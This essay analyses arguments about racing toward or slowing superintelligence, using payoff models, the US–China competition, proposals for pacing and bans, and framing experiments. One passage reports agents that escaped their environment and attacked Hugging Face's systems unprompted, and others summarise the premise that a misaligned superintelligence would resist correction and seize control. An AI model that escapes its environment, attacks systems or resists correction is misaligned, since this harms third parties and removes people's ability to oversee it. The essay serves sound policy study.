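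**In the trust dilemma**, each side prefers to do whatever the other does. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly is worth 0.72 and racing 0.60. If the rival races, going slowly is worth 0.36 and racing 0.40. It is therefore stable for both sides to go slowly or for both to race, and a side races only because it distrusts the other. Going slowly is the better choice if there is more than a 25% chance that the rival will do the same.

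With the last set of beliefs, a side should go slowly even if it is certain that its rival will race. Joining the race would give it a chance of winning but would also raise the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 60%, so its expected value would fall from 0.36 to 0.32.

The last two columns differ only in the risk when both sides race, and the best reply to a racing rival changes when that risk reaches 55%. The claim to be the safer builder bears on that risk. A careful developer may build a safer system than its rival, but joining the race may also push the rival to hurry. Joining is worthwhile only if, on balance, it adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk.

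How bad it would be to lose matters just as much. Suppose the risks stay as they are in the prisoner's dilemma and only the value of losing changes. If that value is below about 0.56, each side should race whatever the other does. Between 0.56 and 0.75, the two sides are in a trust dilemma, and above 0.75 neither should race.

A side that is ahead might reject an agreement because it expects to win the race. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it would prefer a race between both sides to an agreement that gave each an even chance only if it were more than 96% sure of winning. An agreement that preserved some of its lead would be even better for it.

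The model assumes both sides have the same beliefs, but real rivals may not. If one government is optimistic about the danger and holds the beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma column, it will race. A rival with the beliefs in the trust dilemma column will expect this and race too, although it would have gone slowly with a government that shared its beliefs.

### Are the United States and China in a trust dilemma?

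*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if the assumptions made by advocates of racing are true. For the sake of argument, the paper accepts their assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

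One danger is war. A superintelligence that could disable a rival's nuclear weapons would threaten that rival's existence, so the rival would have reason to attack the project's data centers before the project succeeded. Secrecy doesn't remove this danger, because a rival that can't steal the research to keep pace has a stronger reason to attack. If its spies can steal the research, the project loses its lead.

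Another is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but a system that could defeat every army in the world would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. A decisive lead would probably also require progress too rapid for other states to catch up, which would leave little time to develop safeguards.

Even if the system's makers kept control of it, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments, and they could use it to stage a coup. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

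Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with values of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these values, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But this conclusion depends on giving the lone racer only 2. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control, and who trusts the people who would control it, will put that value much higher, which may turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

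They also give an example in which racing is rational. In this example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad, so it should build. But the 20% is a forecast of what China will do without an agreement. If an agreement could bring that chance below 10%, the United States should hold back.

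There is less evidence about China's intentions than race arguments suggest. In a critique of racing for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz found that the Chinese government was pursuing AI mainly for particular applications and had not said clearly whether it wanted AI that could dominate the world. A US congressional commission nevertheless recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Mateusz cites, found that the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI. Mateusz warns that such a program could start the race it was meant to win. The critique dates from early 2025, however, and AI has since become powerful enough that Chinese leaders may have changed their plans.

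### What the winner would win

Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no finish line, unlike the race to put a person on the Moon. Military technologies spread, and a country that leads this year may not lead the next. They think a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If that is what officials mean by winning, they should say so, because voters might not support it.

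Mateusz separates several claims that advocates of racing often treat as one. AI that lets one country dominate the world may be possible even if the United States can't build it soon. Even if it can, racing might be a bad idea given how other countries might respond. The United States failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger than its opponents, so a large lead in AI might not let it dictate terms to China.

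If a lead is temporary, losing the race is not much worse than winning it. In the payoffs above, the value of losing rises toward 1, and the reason to race disappears. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last.

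The best answer for advocates of racing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones. A small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson doubted this would happen because they expected diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. By September Amodei was reporting that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster across the industry. His report makes a lasting lead more plausible, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue long enough to be decisive. Faster progress also makes racing more dangerous, since developers have less time to notice and correct mistakes.

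The fact that people are racing to build a technology is not evidence that they should. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so their chess won't win them anything. In her main comparison, several cities are each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace asks whether knowing that other cities are doing this would be enough to make you want the biggest horse in your own town square.

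She doesn't claim to know what is in the horses. She argues that people use "we have to win" to justify imposing great risks on others, and to justify not trying to negotiate, since they assume their rivals can't be persuaded to stop. Both justifications depend on racing being in the racers' own interest, which can't be inferred from what the other racers do.

### Whether anyone could check

Advocates of racing can accept all this and still say that an agreement is useless without a way to detect cheating. Arms control agreements are rare, and Katzke and Futerman discuss an explanation by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections thorough enough to show whether a state is complying may also reveal its military secrets. A state may prefer an expensive arms race to accepting that risk or relying on weaker inspections that can't detect cheating.

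AI is hard to control by treaty because civilian and military systems look much alike, and both will probably be in use throughout the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty that covers only superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centers that satellites could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could also help detect violations, and states could keep their military systems out of the buildings that inspectors visit.

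This has two difficulties. They acknowledge that superintelligence would be harder to control if developers could train it across many sites or with much less computing power. They also picture a superintelligence project as distinct from ordinary commercial AI, but if commercial systems are already helping to build their successors, as Amodei reports, the project that inspectors need to find may be a company's normal research program.

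But inspections can be far from perfect and still be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a side that caught its rival secretly racing could respond in time to draw level. Racing in secret would then be worth 0.70 if the rival missed it and 0.39 if the rival noticed, so going slowly, at 0.585, would be better if the chance of detection were above 37%. But if AI progress became so fast that a few weeks' head start decided the outcome, finding out after a month would be too late.

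### From "untenable" to "we must slow"

During 2026, several people who had used race arguments began to propose ways of slowing down. Amodei's position changed the most visibly. On January 26, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which gave one of the clearest defenses of the race argument (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company refused to build it, others would build it almost as quickly, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody had a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

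He did allow for "a slight moderation". Democracies could deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the machines for making them, which might hold those countries back by a few years. The democracies could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully. So he already saw a small option between full speed and stopping, and it didn't depend on a rival's consent.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. The signatories wanted the tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

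The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, said that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the situation similarly. Yet signing makes more sense in a trust dilemma, because signers can show rivals that they would slow down if the rivals did. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to make the possible need for coordination common knowledge.

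In August, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). One company's partial pause is much less than an industry-wide slowdown, but it is a counterexample to the claim that competition never allows a company to slow down on its own.

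The next month, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

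His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
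3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei changed his estimates of the danger and of what developers could do with more time. Neither change makes it easier to verify what China is doing. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of later ones. He believes researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. In the payoff model, a higher risk from racing can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma even if inspections do not improve.

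His earlier claim was therefore partly a judgment that slowing down wasn't worth the difficulty of arranging it, as well as a report about what was possible. People who call a slowdown impossible may mean that nobody could arrange one or that nobody has enough reason to try, and a frightening summer can change only the second.

But Amodei has not given up the race argument. In November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit recursive self-improvement, and pace development at the frontier.

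Amodei's plan and his outline for legislation are proposals, and they don't show that rivals will accept a slowdown or comply with one. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both could make a later agreement easier to check, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### Who gains from slowing down

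White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers had mixed reactions to Amodei's September plan. One obvious objection is that slowing down would help China. Suppose China is a year behind and American companies slow to two-thirds of China's speed. China would catch up after three years, in which the Americans would have made two years' progress. The slowdown would therefore have given them one extra year for safety work, equal to their original lead.

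The same is true at any reduced speed. If China doesn't slow down, American companies can't gain more time than their lead without falling behind. To get the two years that Amodei hopes for, they would need a two-year lead or China's cooperation. Export controls could lengthen the lead, and if Chinese companies depend on copying American advances, they would slow down somewhat when American companies did. The objection is therefore strong against a long slowdown by one country, but much weaker against a short one.

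Critics also suspect that pacing would serve the companies that propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A speed limit that applied equally to all companies would tend to preserve their current ranking and make it harder for a newcomer to catch up.

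Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, both responded favorably to Amodei's plan, so it probably doesn't benefit Anthropic alone. But both lead large, established developers, so their support doesn't answer the worry about newcomers. A company can profit from a rule that also makes everyone safer, so Karpf's objection bears mainly on who should write the rule and check that companies follow it. If Anthropic and its competitors set the limits, they will have a reason to choose ones that suit them. A government could instead set the limits and exempt small developers whose systems are well behind the most capable ones.

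## Forced choices in the case for stopping

Amodei and the signatories of the pacing letter want to be able to slow AI down, but Yudkowsky and Soares think slowing down is not enough. In *Resources for Chapter 13*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call a long global ban on advanced AI development "the only real path forward". Together with the book's title, this claim leaves two options, a ban or extinction.

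"Build now or never build" has the same form, so the same standard applies. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that the options they leave out are infeasible or plainly worse than a ban.

### The premises

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. MIRI's essay *The Problem* gives a short version of their argument:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, and human-level systems will probably lead quickly to superintelligence.
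2. A superintelligence will pursue its goals persistently, because that is what makes an AI useful for long and difficult tasks.
3. With present methods, developers cannot reliably choose what those goals are.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist correction and compete with people for control and resources.
5. Developers have to succeed on the first real attempt, because nobody could recover from a failure.

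MIRI supports the third premise with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left more descendants, but people came to want things like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. Training might likewise give an AI goals that match its developers' wishes only in familiar conditions.

The conclusion is narrower than the book's title. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the full claim, which is about superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques and understanding. That leaves open building it safely much later, by other methods. MIRI's research leaders also stop short of certainty, putting the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

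Getting from this danger to a total ban requires a further step, which rules out most of the intermediate options. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous, so preventing superintelligence "essentially amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely".

### The options they reject

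Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for rejecting several of these options, some in the supplement's answers to readers' questions and some in *Can a technology really be stopped?*

| Option | Their reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Wait and see | Nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds are |
| Limit computer chips but allow research | Better algorithms would make a small number of chips dangerous |
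| Rely on shutdown switches in chips and data centers | There may be no warning, or governments may fail to act on one |
| Monitor AI development forever | Monitoring cannot last, so people will eventually need another way out |

They don't say that these are the only alternatives. They accept that some plans would still be available if governments did not stop AI soon, but expect those plans to be harder to carry out, to restrict personal freedom more and to fail more often. Readers can dispute this comparison between the options.

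An argument by elimination also has to show that the remaining option is feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training a leading AI took more than 100,000 specialized chips in 2025, in data centers that used as much power as a small city. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect satellites to find such buildings, and they add that a single Dutch company makes a key machine for producing the chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), concedes that the political will does not yet exist and that further advances in AI could make the treaty less effective.

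Even under the ban, inspectors could let existing chips keep running systems like ChatGPT. In its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI also supports building an "off-switch", meaning the tracking, inspections and chain of command that governments would need to halt AI later. MIRI hopes that more people will support this than a full ban. A government unsure about the danger could build the off-switch to keep that option open.

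MIRI researchers Peter Barnett (not the Mechanize founder) and Aaron Scher argue by elimination most openly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they compare a path that leads to an international halt with a US national project, light regulation, and a world in which countries sabotage each other's AI programs. They judge every path except the halt unacceptably risky.

If people assume a two-way choice from the start, a critic can reply that other options exist. That reply isn't enough when they have already named the other options and rejected them. The critic then has to show that one of the rejected options is better than they think.

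### Whether the middle is closed

In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that the book does not fully explain its premises. In a comment quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says she would agree there is an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone will die. She objects that the book tries to prove that current techniques must fail, when its arguments show only that they might.

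Whether current techniques are certain to fail or only likely to fail matters more for choosing between policies than for deciding whether to worry. If failure is certain, a slower or more careful version of the same project still kills everyone, but if it is only likely, extra time and better tests could save a great many lives.

Kraus (2025), in a review for *Lawfare*, thinks the argument depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The third question is relevant to the missing options because weaker systems might help researchers with alignment, or cause an accident bad enough to make governments act.

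In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book accused the philosopher William MacAskill of putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket. MacAskill answered that this described the book better than him, since he wants society to have more "options and levers". The defender also argued that it is hard to be over 90% confident in everything that would have to go right, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin. This is a strong argument against racing, even for people who don't believe doom is certain, but it does not show that a ban is better than a slowdown.

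*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes one of the missing options, a hard cap on the computing power that AI companies can use for their own research. This would slow the discovery of better algorithms without outlawing research. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a cap would be useless once somebody found a method that needed very little computing power. That reply is stronger the more likely such a discovery is under a cap, but a discovery made in secret could also undermine a ban.

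### Russian roulette

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) write that developing even "safer AI" means playing the game with "a live round in almost every chamber". They believe nobody can control a self-improving AI, even in principle, because people would have to explain, predict and check the choices of something far more intelligent than themselves. Russell also uses the Russian roulette comparison, to condemn companies for gambling with other people's lives.

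The comparison gets the irreversibility right, since a player who loses can't learn from the mistake. If anything, it understates how unfair the risk is, because an ordinary player chooses to play and risks only his own life.

A good safety record can mislead. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each turn, has a 48% chance of surviving four turns, and the fifth is as dangerous as the first. If each new generation of AI brought a separate risk, surviving the earlier generations would be weak evidence that the next one is safe.

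But the comparison leaves out the benefits of superintelligence and the dangers humanity faces without it. Bostrom's surgery comparison includes both, though it makes the patient's death more certain than humanity's.

The number of bullets is also fixed before the game starts, while the risk from AI depends partly on what developers build and how they test it. Hunt and Yampolskiy would deny that testing could make superintelligence safe. Yet they say they would support OpenAI if it stopped building more powerful models and spent all its computing power on aligning AIs with limited abilities, an option that has no equivalent in Russian roulette.

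### Treating the baseline as safe

Hunt and Yampolskiy recommend a pause and add, "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence." That claim is a forecast about the world without superintelligence, and it needs as much support as a forecast that everyone will die without it.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander lists nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that AI might help prevent. He expects that after decades of delay, not centuries, these dangers would outweigh the benefit of delaying further.

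A simple calculation shows how much the baseline matters. As in the surgery example, let the AI risk be 50% today and fall by 10% a year ($k \approx 0.105$). But suppose now that only humanity's survival counts, and that a successful launch would end all other threats of extinction. If $m$ is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

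$$p^*=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

| Yearly chance of extinction from other causes | Launch when AI risk falls to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | forever |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 8.7% | 17 years |

Waiting forever is best only if the baseline is perfectly safe. But even with a very pessimistic annual baseline risk of 1%, the best wait is 17 years, so a dangerous baseline does not by itself justify launching now. The table assumes that safety work keeps succeeding at the same rate, which Hunt and Yampolskiy would reject. It also leaves out individual deaths during the wait, which are central to the surgery argument.

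### The precautionary principle

Hunt and Yampolskiy also appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe. They place the burden of proof on AI companies and say that mere "probabilistic confidence" in safety is unacceptable when the stakes are so high.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. Nobody can prove that a global AI ban is safe, for example. Enforcing it might require oppressive surveillance or provoke a war, and a pandemic might kill people whom a more advanced AI could have saved. The principle would therefore forbid both the technology and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some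 risks and overlook others, partly because of status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are.

Defenders of precaution can reply with a narrower principle that applies only to catastrophic and irreversible harm. Sunstein himself accepts a version of it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued that it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could end in disaster.

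The narrower principle avoids Sunstein's objection in many cases, because most choices risk catastrophe on at most one side. AI is a harder case. People disagree widely about the probabilities, as Gardiner's first condition requires, but a person dying of cancer cares a great deal about what AI might offer. A ban could also be catastrophic if it led to nuclear war. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely than a ban to cause extinction can still favor the ban, but that means comparing probabilities, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

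### How rival camps narrow the choice

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examined one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which works on the harm AI already does to marginalized people.

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt their own remedy. MIRI expects extinction without a global halt, Andreessen expects stagnation without free markets, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities gain power over research. Each camp therefore sees little value in the others' policies. Oldenburg and Papyshev call MIRI's version "starkly binary".

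The comparison shows that people who want to stop AI and people who want to accelerate it can narrow a debate in similar ways. It is less useful for judging who is right, because it looks at how each text presents the future and does not test the reasons given. One text also can't represent a whole camp, and the paper acknowledges that it does not trace how such ideas reach policymakers.

They recommend a "pragmatic" alternative, in which governments record the harm AI does, test rules on a small scale and revise them as evidence comes in. Their model is nuclear regulation, which became stricter after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They admit that people survived those accidents and could learn from them, whereas MIRI expects a catastrophic AI failure to leave no second chance. They leave open whether the analogy holds, but the choice between their approach and MIRI's depends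 heavily on the answer, because a policy of learning from accidents works only if the accidents are survivable.

### A verified slowdown

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. *Plan A* projects superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, and calls for the United States and China to delay it until about 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the current path is a "really scary status quo".

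Under the plan, the two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centers that both could inspect. Companies would keep improving AI, but only up to a ceiling that rose at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts. Researchers would then spend several years using these AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment before anyone built a superintelligence.

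Plan A treats the danger about as seriously as many supporters of a ban do, but its authors consider more than two options. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that they also describe plans to sabotage rivals, to spend a lead on safety, to race, and to shut AI development down. In a discussion of Plan A, one of them wrote that the shutdown "might even be better".

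They prefer the slowdown mainly because they expect any agreement to collapse eventually. Alexander cites New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in 2026. The authors also estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country could use these to gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, training a dangerous AI would keep getting cheaper.

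Soares called the plan the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts it would work as written. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. Still, he thinks attempting the slowdown might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut AI development down, so the plan "doesn't look completely fatal".

The choice between a ban and a slowdown depends on how safe each would be if it held and how likely it is to hold. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project, with a 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed and 40% if regulators require companies to show that their systems are safe. Suppose that a slowdown reduces the risk to 40% if it holds, a ban reduces it to 5% if it holds, and the risk is the same as at full speed if either fails. The ban is then better if it is more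 than half as likely to hold as the slowdown. Someone closer to Soares might put the risk at 90% at full speed and 80% under a slowdown, in which case the ban is better if it is more than about an eighth as likely to hold.

Gan also models how long a pause could last. In the model, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips, so the later a country secretly restarted, the faster it could advance. A country six months behind a leader that had stopped would need 12 months to catch up if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it restarted after two years. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, still well short of Plan A's five-year pause.

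These figures are based on computing power doubling every six months throughout the pause. An agreement that also limited new chips should last longer, which favors Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal to stop making them. But that also favors a middle course that one commenter suggested in the discussion of Plan A. Governments would severely restrict the supply of computing power and let research on algorithms continue more slowly, which the commenter thought could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years.

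## Experiments on forced choices, sure losses and inevitable outcomes

Supporters and opponents of building AI both leave out options, treat losses as certain and call outcomes inevitable. Psychologists have studied how these framings affect decisions, mostly by asking people about shopping, money and imaginary diseases. Their experiments help explain why a weak argument for launching superintelligence might persuade people, but they can't show whether any particular argument is sound.

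### Being able to choose neither

In 2003 the marketing researchers Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson reported experiments in which some people had to pick a product from a list, while others could also decline to buy anything. When people could decline, products that were average in every respect lost a larger proportion of their support than the others. Being able to decline also weakened the "compromise effect", in which an option gains support because it lies between two extremes.

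This is probably because a middling option is easy to defend. Undecided people choose it if they have to choose something, but otherwise choose nothing. Suppose 100 officials vote on two plans for developing a technology, and 60 choose the careful plan over the fast one. If they could also vote "not yet", 25 of the careful plan's supporters and five of the fast plan's might do so. The plans would then be tied at 35, even though nobody had changed their view of which was better.

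Dhar and Simonson also found that being able to decline strengthened the "attraction effect", in which an option becomes more popular when the list includes another that is clearly worse than it. An adviser could in theory exploit this by adding an inferior version of a favored plan. But *The Limits of Attraction* found only five studies that had produced the effect without highly stylized choices. Most experiments describe each option with a couple of numbers, such as a television's picture quality and price, but policies are rarely that simple.

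An American poll shows how much people's answers to questions about AI depend on the alternative offered. For the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between policies presented in pairs. The policies included a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's that would last until research proved them safe.

| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
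|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| More powerful AI | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

These answers are consistent. Most voters seem to rank standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But an advocate could say that voters want a ban by quoting only the top row, or that they reject it by quoting only the next row.

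The poll's respondents came from opt-in online panels. It replaced one alternative with another instead of offering all three policies together. It also described the standards as preventing AI from helping to make bioweapons or from escaping human control. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that any standards could reliably do this, so they could say that the most popular option doesn't exist.

### The disease problem

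In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 600 lives were at stake. Each student read one of two descriptions of the same options and chose between a program with a certain outcome and a gamble.

| Wording | Sure program | Gamble | Chose the sure program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved (152 students) | 200 people saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Die (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

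Most students avoided the gamble when they read about lives saved and took it when they read about deaths, although every program saves 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explained it with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. Under this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The value of a gamble that gives outcome $x$ with probability $p$ and outcome $y$ with probability $q$ is generally

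$$V=\pi(p)\,v(x)+\pi(q)\,v(y)$$

Here $v$ measures how good or bad a gain or loss feels, and $\pi$ is the weight a person gives to a probability. Each extra gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than gains of the same size. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and high ones.

Suppose a gain or loss feels as large as the square root of the number of lives involved, and people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth only 8.2. But 400 certain deaths are worth −20, while a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −16.3, so the gamble looks better. Someone who judged this way would gamble even if the chance of 600 deaths rose to 80%, which would kill 480 people on average.

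Money produced the same pattern. Offered a sure loss of \$750 or a 75% chance of losing \$1,000, 87% of respondents gambled. The same people also chose between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25% chance of winning \$1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. Each choice seems reasonable, but 73% of respondents picked this pair, and together the two choices are worse than the opposite pair:

| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance |
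|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | win \$240 | lose \$760 |
| Risky gain and sure loss | win \$250 | lose \$750 |

When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined results, all chose the better pair. A group that played a version of the original problem for real money made much the same mistake as the first group. People who consider a technology's benefits in one meeting and its dangers in another could make a similar error, since they would not compare the combined results in either meeting.

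### How well the effect has held up

The disease problem is one of the most frequently repeated experiments in psychology. The Many Labs project, an international effort to replicate well-known findings, confirmed the effect in 36 samples with 6,344 participants. The largest test, *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021), used answers collected from 88,181 people in 47 countries early in the pandemic. The odds of choosing the sure program were about three and a half times as high when the question mentioned lives saved rather than deaths. The effect was somewhat larger than in Many Labs and varied considerably between countries.

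Large replications support the finding that people are more willing to gamble when they face a certain loss, but even then most people do not always gamble. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave similar problems about disease, drought, investment and wildfire to 1,697 American adults. With the standard wording, 24% gambled when they read about gains and 47.5% when they read about losses. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, which repeated a related problem about money, 84% chose the sure option for gains and 56% chose it for losses.

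### Exactly 400 deaths, or at least 400

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out that the standard wording of the sure program, "200 people are saved," does not specify what happens to the other 400, whereas the wording of the gamble states both possible results.

In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel argued that many people fill this gap by reading the numbers as minimums. On average, the sure program is better than the gamble if at least 200 people will be saved, but worse if at least 400 will die. People who read the problem this way are responding sensibly to two different descriptions. In one of Mandel's experiments, 64% of the 147 participants said they had read an incompletely described number as "at least", and 30% as exact.

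In another experiment, Mandel added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the sure program when its outcome was described as 200 people saved, and 26% chose it when the outcome was described as 400 people dying, a gap of 32 percentage points. With "exactly", the gap shrank to 16 points (59% and 43%). But each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant.

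Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment before Mandel's paper appeared in print, with about 98 people per group. They found a strong framing effect even with the more precise wording. A colleague who used "exactly" in a yearly classroom exercise had found the same effect. Among 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain, but only 25% chose to let 400 die. Mandel disputed parts of the replication and its interpretation in a reply on his own website.

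DeKay instead varied which half of each option people read about. The table shows the share who gambled, averaged over the four kinds of problem.

| What the description included | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 24% | 47.5% |
| Both sides of both options | 25% | 35% |
| Only the bad side of the sure option and the good side of the gamble | 62% | 82% |
| Only the good side of the sure option and the bad side of the gamble | 11% | 21% |

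Full descriptions reduced the gap between gains and losses from 24 points to 10. So Mandel was right that incomplete descriptions matter, and they probably account for much of the original effect, but not all of it.

The bottom two rows matter most for arguments about technology. Among people who read about losses, the share who gambled ranged from 21% to 82%, depending on which true facts the question included. "Without this technology we will all die, but with it we might live for centuries" gives only the bad side of holding back and the good side of going ahead. "We can keep the lives we have, or risk killing everybody" does the reverse. Listeners can correct for this by asking what each option would do to the people left out of its description.

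### Baselines of certain death or defeat

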